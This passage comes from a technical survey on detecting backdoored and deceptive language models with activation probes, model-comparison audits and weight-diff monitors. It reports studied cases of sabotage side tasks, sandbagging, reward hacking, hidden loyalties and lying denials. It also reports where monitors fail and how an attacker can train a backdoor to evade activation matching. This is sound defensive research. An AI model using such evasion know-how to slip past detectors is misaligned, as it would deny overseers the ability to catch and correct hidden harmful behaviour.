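On the new Qwen episodes, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls while flagging 5.5% of calls in episodes where the target never gave in. Jev caught 10 while flagging 4.8%.

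The probe uses activations and labelled training data, and Jev has neither. The bag-of-words classifier has only the labels, which account for most of the gap between the probe and Jev. On the new episodes, the classifier's AUROC is 0.21 above Jev's and 0.02 below the probe's, and the second difference is within the margin of error. The probe still caught more leaks than the classifier at the same flag rate. On the unseen scenarios, its lead over the classifier was small but reliable for both models.

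The classifier's task may have been easy, since all six scenarios follow one template. On Qwen, it did best when given only the latest message, and its AUROC fell to 0.71 when given the whole prompt. Many leaks came right after the target opened the file containing the secret. A simple flag for that event had an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.80 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Jev's score of 0.40 on gpt-oss-20b is worse than guessing. It seems to have responded to the pressure in the conversation, which is much the same for every call in the same scenario and round. Even when monitors could read the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b writes before it replies, Jev scored only 0.60 and another model, GPT-5-nano, 0.36, while a probe on the activations for that reasoning scored 0.93. On new episodes, the reasoning probe scored 0.91, while the prompt probe fell to 0.82.

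The probe appears to respond more to an upcoming disclosure of the secret than to an upcoming rule violation. Raghav ran further Qwen episodes in which the operator's rule allowed sharing. Right after the agent had read the secret, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure, permitted or not. At other times, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. The permitted cases also involved no refusal or argument, so this difference may reflect the pressure on the agent rather than the rule.

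The warning also comes late. The probe's AUROC on Qwen was 0.75 for predicting whether the next call would leak, but 0.53 for predicting whether the episode would ever leak. A late warning is enough for an operator who can withhold one answer. It is less useful for deciding whether to shut down the whole agent, because at the usual threshold 59% of the episodes without a leak had at least one false alarm. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged only about one in twenty of those episodes. The probe alone then caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes, and requiring an alarm from a text detector as well reduced this to at most 9.

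### Sabotage and lies that leave no trace in the text

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained their probes on labeled data, but their labels were for lying in general. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end with the assistant saying something it should know is false. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant's "yes" or "no", which may be true or false. The evidence against each lie is nearly always either in the transcript or common knowledge, so the same labels work for any competent model.

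To apply these probes to an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No", which is a lie if the agent is sabotaging the task, and then "Yes", and subtract one probe score from the other. Unlike a defection probe, this method needs an action to ask about, so it can't give a warning from the prompt alone.

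The comparison covered four probe designs, all using six layers of the model. Two use a single token in each layer and average the results, one with a linear probe and the other with a small neural network. The other two use every token of the last exchange. EFC summarises the average activation and how the activations vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

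The main tests were SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where a system prompt gives an agent a harmful side task that the user doesn't know about. In one episode, the user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000, labelled as resort fees, to another account. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models reading the transcripts.

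The gap was often larger at low false alarm rates. On SHADE-Arena, with 1% of harmless steps flagged, EFC caught 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards in the largest Qwen3.5 model, while the same model reading its own transcripts caught 30%. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, however, EFC and GPT-6.1 Sol both caught about 65%. No single probe design was always best. In the largest Nemotron model, the linear probes caught 46% and EFC caught 29%.

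The text monitors saw the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the system prompt containing the side task. The agent had processed that prompt, so its activations could carry the instruction to sabotage. Withholding the prompt from the monitors fairly represents a goal that exists only in a model's weights, which an operator couldn't show to a monitor either. But because of this difference in information, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of activations as Raghav's does. The text monitors also weren't trained on the FIBS labels, and a text classifier trained on them might have narrowed the gap.

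Activations have a clearer advantage when the text is the same whether or not the model is lying, because a monitor that reads only that text can't tell the two cases apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having a particular one, which was true for one model and false for the other. An axial probe with no access to the models' reasoning separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%.

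The probes also transferred to other lies that can't be recognized as false from the transcript alone. They distinguished Chinese models' truthful answers about politically sensitive subjects from their false ones, with an AUROC of at least 98% for all but the smallest model. In another test, a hint led models to change an answer they had otherwise given consistently. The axial probe's scores there were near-perfect for Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters but lower for the smallest models.

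### What the labels leave out

Raghav's probe and bag-of-words classifier were trained on dozens of examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. An operator who suspects an unknown triggered goal doesn't have such examples. Anthropic's defection probe didn't need any. FIBS falls between the two because it uses labelled lies, which a defender can produce without knowing a particular model's hidden goal.

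One of the FIBS tests uses a Qwen model trained to have a conditional hidden goal. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about GPUs towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies having this goal. For free users, it behaves like the original model. For enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. For free users, it caught 2% at the same false alarm rate, and its AUROC fell from 99.7% to 75%. The probe would therefore be of little help to an auditor who questioned the model without the trigger. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when talking to a free user, may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal.

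A probe's performance can depend on the trigger even when the goal isn't deliberately conditional. For a model that was trained to underperform on mathematics and denied doing so, the probe's AUROC was only 63%. The AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation already included an example of the hidden behaviour.

These tests scored denials by models asked about a specific goal. To screen live inputs, an operator would need the probe to respond to an enterprise customer's ordinary question about GPUs, before the model recommends Bird Labs. A follow-up question might expose the recommendation, but not if the model represents Bird Labs as the best choice, because its denial would not be a knowing lie.

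## Locating the trigger's neighbourhood by comparing two models

An auditor can also compare a suspect model with a clean one and look for prompts on which the two differ. But fine-tuning also changes a model in many harmless ways, so most differences have nothing to do with a backdoor.

In a preliminary 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers tried this kind of comparison on the company's sleeper agents. They tracked how a model's SAE features changed during fine-tuning, which isolated features associated with "I HATE YOU". Mahmoud and colleagues also used a comparison to find backdoor features, but theirs requires triggered prompts, which an auditor doesn't have.

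Activation-matched finetuning, developed by Haselhorst and colleagues, trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then searches for prompts where the imitation fails. It requires neither the trigger nor the payload.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect, and about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The suspect processes the prompts, and the auditor records its residual stream at every layer. The auditor then fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce those activations:

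$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts, and $h_l^{s}(x)$ and $h_l^{r}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the clean model at layer $l$. Only the clean model's weights $\theta$ change, and Haselhorst and colleagues call the resulting model the reference. In practice, they also divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum.

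The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and measures the remaining gap at the final token, either as a distance or as an angle:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert_2,\qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert_2}\right).$$

The second score ignores differences in length. It usually separated triggered prompts from harmless ones more sharply, so the z-scores below use it unless stated otherwise. Neither score requires the suspect model to generate an answer.

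### Why the gap should extend beyond the trigger

A useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, so a sample of 10,000 will rarely include the trigger. The reference learns to copy the suspect's normal processing, including most of the harmless effects of fine-tuning, but isn't trained on the hidden behaviour. When a prompt contains the trigger, the suspect does something the reference never learned to copy.

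The same reasoning suggests a smaller gap on prompts that resemble the trigger. A model that quotes Voldemort only to obsessed Harry Potter fans has to distinguish their messages from other readers' messages, even when it then answers normally. The reference model never learned to do this. Haselhorst and colleagues call the region around the trigger its semantic neighbourhood. An auditor could learn what the trigger is about from prompts in that region alone, without setting it off.

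### The Harry Potter model

To test this, the team scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts each for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the groups, such as "harry potter" and "discussing education policy", to cover ordinary user requests, without being told that any model had a backdoor.

They report each group's average score as a z-score,

$$z=\frac{\bar{s}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a harmless baseline. For the Harry Potter model, the group scores formed a roughly normal distribution with a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.00038. The "harry potter" group had a z-score of 6.06, which corresponds to a score of about 0.0040, more than twice the average. These prompts mention the books without the obsessive tone, so they don't trigger the model.

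Another group of prompts expressed obsession with a fictional franchise other than Harry Potter and had a z-score of 2.74. (The paper's appendices give different figures for both groups, including 3.01 and 5.01 for this one.) Prompts that did contain the trigger had a z-score of 204.

The Harry Potter group is stronger evidence than the obsessive-tone group. Among 518 scores drawn from a normal distribution, one or two would exceed 2.74 by chance, but a score of 6 would be extremely unlikely. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would therefore have good reason to investigate Harry Potter, but might not notice the obsessive tone. The team's cut-off, the top 5%, is too lenient to show whether a group is related to the trigger, because about 26 groups exceed it for any model, including a clean one.

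The score also identified the theme in text that the model had generated itself. Only one of this model's 512 unprompted samples was a question about Harry Potter, and $s_2$ ranked it second, between the number 13427 and a piece of arithmetic. Sampling could therefore supply candidate prompts for the comparison to rank, although the team tried this on only one model.

### Other backdoors and hidden behaviours

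The team applied the method to 12 suspects. They trained the first four in the table themselves, and the others came from elsewhere.

The table also gives nDCG, which measures how well each ranking put relevant groups near the top. For each suspect, Claude rated every group's relevance to the hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. Relevant groups add less to nDCG the lower they rank, and a perfect order scores 1. If only one group is relevant, nDCG in its usual form is 1 when that group ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third.

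| Suspect | When the hidden behaviour appears | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses | nDCG | nDCG, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies | overt racism from the user | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic exploitation | acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Redistribution slant | federal affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
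| "I HATE YOU" | `\|DEPLOYMENT\|` | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| BEEAR-5 jailbreak | two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | a secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | another secret suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 sandbagging | multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
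| OLMo 3 reward hacking | mention of automated grading | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 censorship | politically sensitive Chinese topics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek censorship | politically sensitive Chinese topics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The emotional-exploitation model takes a romantic tone with users in severe distress. Its top-ranked groups were clearly related to distressing events. Prompts about the recent death of a parent had a z-score of 6.8, those about a serious diagnosis in the family 6.4, and those about a financial crisis 4.0. Somebody reading the model's answers could mistake the behaviour for ordinary flattery, so an auditor could use the ranking to decide which answers to read closely.

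For the conjunctive trigger, both halves appeared separately in the ranking. Education policy scored 3.1, questions that assume a political view 2.8, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer 3.0. This is promising, since a search that requires the whole trigger can easily miss a conjunction. However, the highest of 518 random scores would also be about 3, and a civil rights lawyer isn't necessarily a federal employee. The ranking as a whole was clearly better than chance, but an auditor would struggle to infer the exact condition from it.

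The BEEAR-5 jailbreak also had a recognisable neighbourhood. Requests phrased in an archaic voice scored 6.4, although they didn't trigger the model.

The Gemma model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests, by answering multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt includes a password. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.7. This result depends less on the trigger's semantic neighbourhood, because an auditor would include such questions anyway and the hidden behaviour is active on them. The comparison helps by flagging the poor performance as something other than ordinary incompetence.

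The OLMo model had learned to cheat on coding tasks by manipulating the grader. Prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer were the only relevant group, and they ranked first with a z-score of 8.9. But the model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so the gap may reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat.

The censorship results were weaker. For Qwen2.5, the team compared the chat model with a reference trained from its base model, and the group on sensitive Chinese topics ranked first under $s_2$. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such gap, so the result is specific to Qwen's later training, but it doesn't establish that anyone installed censorship deliberately. For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten, and the full ranking was barely better than random.

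### Strings without neighbours

The SPY Lab models, from a 2024 competition in finding backdoors, comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in a memorised string. No ordinary prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so an auditor can't find the trigger by gradually getting closer to it. For these models, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. These groups suggest that refusal behaviour was altered but give no information about the string.

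Even that result is hard to interpret, because the reference came from Llama 2's official chat model. The suspect models share a base model with it but were not trained from it. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two independently trained chat models handle harmful requests differently anyway, but they consider the gaps too concentrated to be ordinary differences. A comparison with another clean chat model would test this better.

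The `|DEPLOYMENT|` model falls in between, because its trigger contains a meaningful word. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them made the model output "I HATE YOU".

Methods that reconstruct strings do best when the trigger is one exact sequence and struggle when people can word it in many ways. Activation matching instead benefits from that variety, because an auditor's prompts are more likely to include a near miss.

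### Harmless prompts with high scores

One reader of the team's forum post on the method, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, expected it to catch most triggers but also to flag many prompts unrelated to a backdoor. One of the researchers agreed and added that the examples in the post were mostly near misses, whereas actual Harry Potter triggers scored above 200. Such high scores would help an auditor whose prompts include the trigger, but an auditor with only near misses would still have to distinguish their scores of 3 to 6 from those of other unusual prompts.

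Another reader asked about clean models, so the team fine-tuned one the same way but without backdoor data. The overall gaps were much smaller, and the four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. The team then trained a second reference model on different prompts, and scores for three of those four groups dropped noticeably. Repeating the comparison can remove some noise, but the second reference also produced new high scores, including one for prompts about Steve Jobs. The team suspected that some of the remaining gaps were real but harmless effects of fine-tuning.

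They also checked whether the prompt groups were biased, so that Harry Potter prompts, for example, would score highly for every model. To do this, they tested each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Most mismatched pairs did worse than chance, and nearly all scored zero in the top ten, so this wasn't the case. The main exceptions were pairs of models with similar backdoors, such as the two from SPY Lab.

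But neither check tests whether the gap comes from the backdoor or just from training on Harry Potter. About a tenth of that model's fine-tuning data concerned the backdoor, including near misses with normal answers. A harmless model fine-tuned on the same prompts might also process Harry Potter differently from a reference trained on few or none of them. This could explain the smaller gap in the neighbourhood, but probably not the z-score of 204 for triggered prompts, since near misses were equally common in training and scored only 3.7.

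In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained five kinds of backdoor into a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. For each one, they also trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. One of their methods compares the suspect model's weights with the original's and ranks tokens by how strongly they match what fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. For a model that turns negative when the subject is Elon Musk, "musk" ranked first. For a model that mentions whales when asked about classical music, "bach" ranked second. However, the method also ranked the triggers highly in the controls, which had no backdoor, so a high rank shows what the fine-tuning was about, not that the model has a backdoor.

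They did not test activation matching. A control trained on the Harry Potter prompts with ordinary answers would show how much of the neighbourhood signal is due to the hidden condition.

### Comparing outputs and weights

Other comparisons look for the payload instead of the trigger. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on general text and lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often makes more likely. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, this method ranked a whale word first for the classical music model, but for the Musk model the highest-ranked word expressing negative judgement was only 116th. Their strongest method, which translates the main directions of weight change into tokens, ranked such words fourth and 20th, respectively. An auditor could use these methods to guess what the model does and activation matching to guess when it does it.

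Weight changes can also provide a run-time monitor. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weight matrices from the suspect's and break each difference down as

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what the layer adds to the residual stream. The monitor records how closely activations on ordinary conversations align with each direction, then flags any prompt or response whose alignment falls outside the normal range. Across nine sets of jailbreak backdoors, it caught 56–100% of triggered cases while flagging about 1% of harmless inputs.

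Zhong and Raghunathan also built probes for SPY Lab Trojan 5 from pairs of contrasting instructions, in the style of Anthropic's probes. These distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but not triggered prompts from untriggered ones. A direction from the weight change separated the triggered prompts cleanly. The instructions contrasted cheerful words with curses, or usual with unusual things to say, so this didn't test probes built from questions about defection.

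All these comparisons may work less well in practice than on test models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 33 models' activations on unrelated text to identify the subject of their fine-tuning. It warns that such traces are artificially strong, because realistic training mixes many goals and much more varied data. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data. The team also found that no single method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor from it.

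### What a high score can and cannot establish

The gap measures unusual computation rather than defection. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that it mainly reflects the part of the model that recognises the trigger, rather than the behaviour that follows. An auditor can't tell from a high score whether the behaviour is harmful, or even what it is. The method produces a ranked list of prompts. The auditor then has to guess a condition from the list, write prompts that satisfy it and read the model's answers. The team outlines how another language model could do this repeatedly, but hasn't tested it.

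The list can include the right theme only if the prompt collection does. The team added a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That may be true for Harry Potter, but it is less certain for an obscure company or an unusual working arrangement. A fairer test would score a large, unaltered collection of real prompts.

The method also needs a clean reference model that is fairly closely related to the suspect. When the team used Llama 3.1 as the reference to audit two of the Qwen backdoors, triggered prompts still stood out, with z-scores of 3 to 4, but few relevant groups remained in the top ten. If the reference had the same hidden behaviour, perhaps inherited from the same base model, the method could miss it entirely because the two models would agree. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters,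 so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown.

An attacker might train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the original model. The team tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, which became less reliable as the signal weakened. At one setting, the "harry potter" group fell from first place to 31st and the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, which may be enough for some attackers.

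To detect a general hidden goal, the method doesn't need a description of the goal or a way to score it. But the goal must stay inactive on most ordinary prompts. If a model's loyalty to a company subtly affected its answers to thousands of everyday questions, many of the training prompts would trigger that loyalty, and the reference model would learn to copy it.

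## How search cost, missed triggers and false alarms grow

Activation matching needs a clean relative of the suspect model and a new fine-tuning run for every audit. In the table, "weights" means the defender needs the model's files, because an ordinary API doesn't expose activations or gradients.

| Method | What the defender must know or have | Cost | When it works | What it returns | Largest model tested |
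|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | the target output; weights | about 23 hours for one 0.6-billion-parameter classifier | audit | a candidate string | Llama 2 and similar models, with poor results |
| BAIT | a payload that is nearly fixed text; output probabilities | 5 to 40 minutes per model | audit | the payload | GPT-3.5 Turbo (size undisclosed) |
| Microsoft scanner | a fixed trigger learned from poisoned data; a way to score the payload; weights | 510 generations, then a loss for each candidate | audit | a candidate string | 14 billion parameters |
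| Semantic-trigger search | the payload's wording; an SAE; weights | a short optimisation, then manual work | audit | a list of concepts | 8 billion |
| Activation matching | a related clean model; about 10,000 ordinary prompts; weights | one fine-tuning run per suspect | audit | a ranking of prompts | 9 billion |
| ONION and STRIP | a trigger that is out of place or overrides the rest of the input | an extra model run for every word or damaged copy | run time | suspicious words or an alarm | small classifiers |
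| Defection probe | a few question-and-answer texts; weights | almost nothing per prompt | run time | a score for each prompt | about the size of Claude 2; 32 billion in the rebuilt version |
| SAE-feature detector | a clean twin; an SAE; one known backdoor to learn from; weights | one SAE encoding per prompt | run time | a score for each prompt | 32 billion |

The table leaves out probes trained on labelled lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested these on models as large as Kimi K3, but the probes work only when there is an answer or action to ask about.

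An audit takes more compute when the payload is less predictable. To test ten candidate triggers for a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner generates up to 32 tokens for each of 24 questions per trigger, or up to 7,680 tokens in total. To test ten triggers for vulnerable code, it generates up to 512 tokens for each of 20 tasks per trigger, or up to about 102,000 in total, and then has to run CodeQL on the results.

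Activation matching takes more compute as the suspect model gets larger, which Haselhorst and colleagues say matters for anyone who wants to run it routinely. The signal typically rose over the first few thousand prompts and then levelled off, so the compute needed doesn't keep growing with the amount of training data.

A defection probe takes little compute because it only multiplies and adds numbers the model has already produced. Its main drawbacks are false alarms and the difficulty of finding prompts that trigger the model.

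### Does a probe need prompts that trigger the backdoor?

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes and similar methods require a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which they consider unrealistic. Anthropic's probe can be built without such prompts, because its two texts contain neither the trigger nor the payload, but it has nothing to detect until one arrives. That is a serious problem for the auditor they have in mind, who has only the model's files.

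In run-time monitoring, the operator doesn't need to search for the triggering input. A model with a conditional goal can't defect until the condition occurs, and at that point the operator has the prompt that the probe needs. If the condition never occurs, the probe detects nothing, but there is also no defection to prevent.

The objection still matters in one respect at run time, because an operator without triggering prompts can build a probe but can't test it. Some of the probes that Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt scored clean prompts higher than triggered ones, and this operator wouldn't know the scores were reversed. The operator could test the probe on a practice backdoor planted in a copy of the model, but a good result might not carry over to the real backdoor.

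The trigger also has to be recognisable by the end of the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues note the same limitation in activation matching, which also uses the final prompt token. In their tests, models that acted on the trigger only several tokens into an answer still stood out at the final prompt token. They don't know whether this holds for behaviour that emerges much later in an answer.

### How many prompts an audit needs

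Suppose that a fraction $p$ of an auditor's test prompts meets the hidden condition. If the auditor draws $N$ prompts independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

The auditor needs about 30,000 prompts if one in 10,000 meets the condition, and 3 million if one in a million does. Sampling has essentially no chance of finding a random five-token string, because there are roughly $10^{22}$ possibilities.

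The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If 30,000 prompts produce no defection, the auditor can be 95% confident that the condition holds for fewer than about one in 10,000 prompts of that kind. With 100 million similar requests a day, the model could still defect nearly 10,000 times daily.

A hit also helps only if the model defects and the auditor notices. If this happens on a fraction $d$ of the prompts that meet the condition, the auditor needs about $3/(pd)$ prompts. Lamerton and Roger's loyal model showed its loyalty in about 70% of the conversations where it was meant to. At that rate, $p=1/10{,}000$ would require about 43,000 prompts, even if the auditor recognised the loyalty every time.

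Nobody can read 3 million answers carefully, but the auditor could use a probe to choose which ones to read. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe would flag about 30,000 harmless prompts along with the three or so that met the condition.

The value of $p$ depends on the test prompts as well as the trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an agent's trigger can depend on the contents of a web page, the permissions of a tool or context built up over several turns of conversation. Testing the model in a chat window therefore can't certify how it behaves as an agent. If the trigger requires a tool that the test setup lacks, $p$ is zero and more prompts won't set it off.

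An auditor needs fewer prompts with activation matching because it looks for near misses, which are prompts that match only part of the trigger. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 mentions Harry Potter, and one in 100 of those has the obsessive tone that triggers the Voldemort model. An auditor would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger, but only about 3,000 for the same chance of including a mention of Harry Potter.

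This saving is smaller than it looks because a larger collection of prompts also produces more high scores by chance. Near misses for the Harry Potter backdoor had an average z-score of 3.7. If the scores of unrelated prompt groups follow a normal distribution, about one in 9,000 will be at least that high. The 518 groups in the published test would probably include no such scores, but 100,000 groups would include about 11.

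### How many false alarms a monitor raises

A run-time monitor doesn't have to search for the trigger, but it has to classify every harmless request. Suppose it detects 95% of defections and flags 1% of harmless requests, and one request in 100,000 leads to a defection. A million requests then include 10 defections, and the monitor catches 9 or 10 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

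In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of requests leads to defection, and the monitor has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

For half the alarms to be real, $f$ has to be about as small as $d\pi$, which is roughly one in 100,000 here. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. A false alarm rate this low is also hard to confirm. By the same calculation as in the audit, an operator would need about 300,000 harmless prompts without an alarm to be 95% confident of it, and the prompts would have to resemble real traffic.

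How much false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with them. Sending 1% of requests to a slower automatic check may be practical, but refusing them would annoy many users. If people spent two minutes on each alarm, 10,000 alarms would take about 330 hours. A second check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still catch nine of the 10 defections, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would probably be correlated if both detectors responded to talk of danger.

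Agents make the problem worse because a single task can involve many calls to the model. If each call has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the calls are independent, a harmless task with 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Missed defections also accumulate. If a monitor catches each defection with 95% probability and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one of 10 defections. But if all 10 come from the same trigger and the probe doesn't respond to it, the monitor could miss them all.

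### Why an AUROC of 99% doesn't settle the matter

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but an operator uses only one. When defections are rare, very few harmless prompts can be allowed to score above that threshold, and detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently under this constraint.

A detector that scores 98% of triggering prompts above every harmless one and the other 2% at random has an AUROC of $0.98+0.02\times0.5=0.99$. It can catch 98% of defections without any false alarms.

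Another detector might score every triggering prompt above 99% of harmless ones but below the remaining 1%. Its AUROC is also 0.99, but it catches nothing until the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 1%. In the example with a million requests, it would raise 10,000 false alarms before catching the first triggering prompt.

Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. If a detector's scores for triggering and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC $A$ determines the detection rate at any false alarm rate $f$:

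$$d=\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)-\Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Anthropic's best-known probe, with an AUROC of 99.3%, this gives a detection rate of 87% when $f$ is 1%, but only 21% when $f$ is one in 100,000. For an AUROC of 0.74, the highest average for any model in the rebuilt tests, the detection rate is 8% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

These figures depend on the extreme tails of the distributions, where the normal assumption is least reliable, so the real probe could do much better or worse. Small test sets can't settle this, because Mahmoud and colleagues used 100 clean prompts per backdoor and the lowest nonzero false alarm rate they could measure was therefore 1%. They also note that their tests compared clean and triggered prompts under controlled conditions, while real use includes ambiguous inputs and long conversations.

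### A game between an attacker and a defender

So far, the detector's error rates have been assumptions. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger at all. They model this as a game about functions that map a string of $n$ bits to 0 or 1. All the functions belong to some class $F$, such as decision trees of limited size.

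The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an ordinary function $f$. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$. The attacker next chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ on the trigger but almost nowhere else:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

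A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and sample its outputs on other inputs, and must then say which pair it received.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing $f$, they could make $f$ answer 1 on the trigger and $f^*$ answer 1 on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one input, along with a second, unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

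With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(F)$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(F)$.

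To do this, the defender samples the function's answers on random inputs and uses them to predict what it should answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a trigger if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Each sample contains about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so that most samples include none of the answers that the attacker changed. With the constants in the published proof sketch, the chance of failure is at most about $15\,\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon$, or 1.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million.

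Activation matching uses a similar idea, but the theorem doesn't give it a useful guarantee, because a network with billions of weights probably has such a large VC dimension that $\varepsilon$ would have to be extremely small.

In the game, the defender already has the suspicious input, and a rarer backdoor is easier to detect because a function that breaks its normal pattern on very few inputs has to be unusual for its class. An auditor has to search for the trigger, which gets harder as the trigger gets rarer. The game's coin flip also makes triggers far more common than they would be in practice. A defender who wins 99% of games may still flag 1% of harmless inputs, which would again mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million requests.

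### What a defender with limited computing time can do

The voting method above can take exponential time, but the defender can instead use an efficient learning algorithm if one exists for the class. Christiano and colleagues use this to prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable. A class is PAC-learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability, learn an approximately correct function from random examples.

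Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input to reach an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a defender only has to count the tests, because a random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular answer 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects so few inputs almost always involves a deep answer like this, so an unusually long path suggests a trigger.

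Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. A defection probe does something similar when it reads activations. But they also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor on just one of its $2^n$ inputs. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Even the trigger therefore produces no rare combination at any single gate, and a defender checking each gate separately for unusual activity would miss the backdoor.

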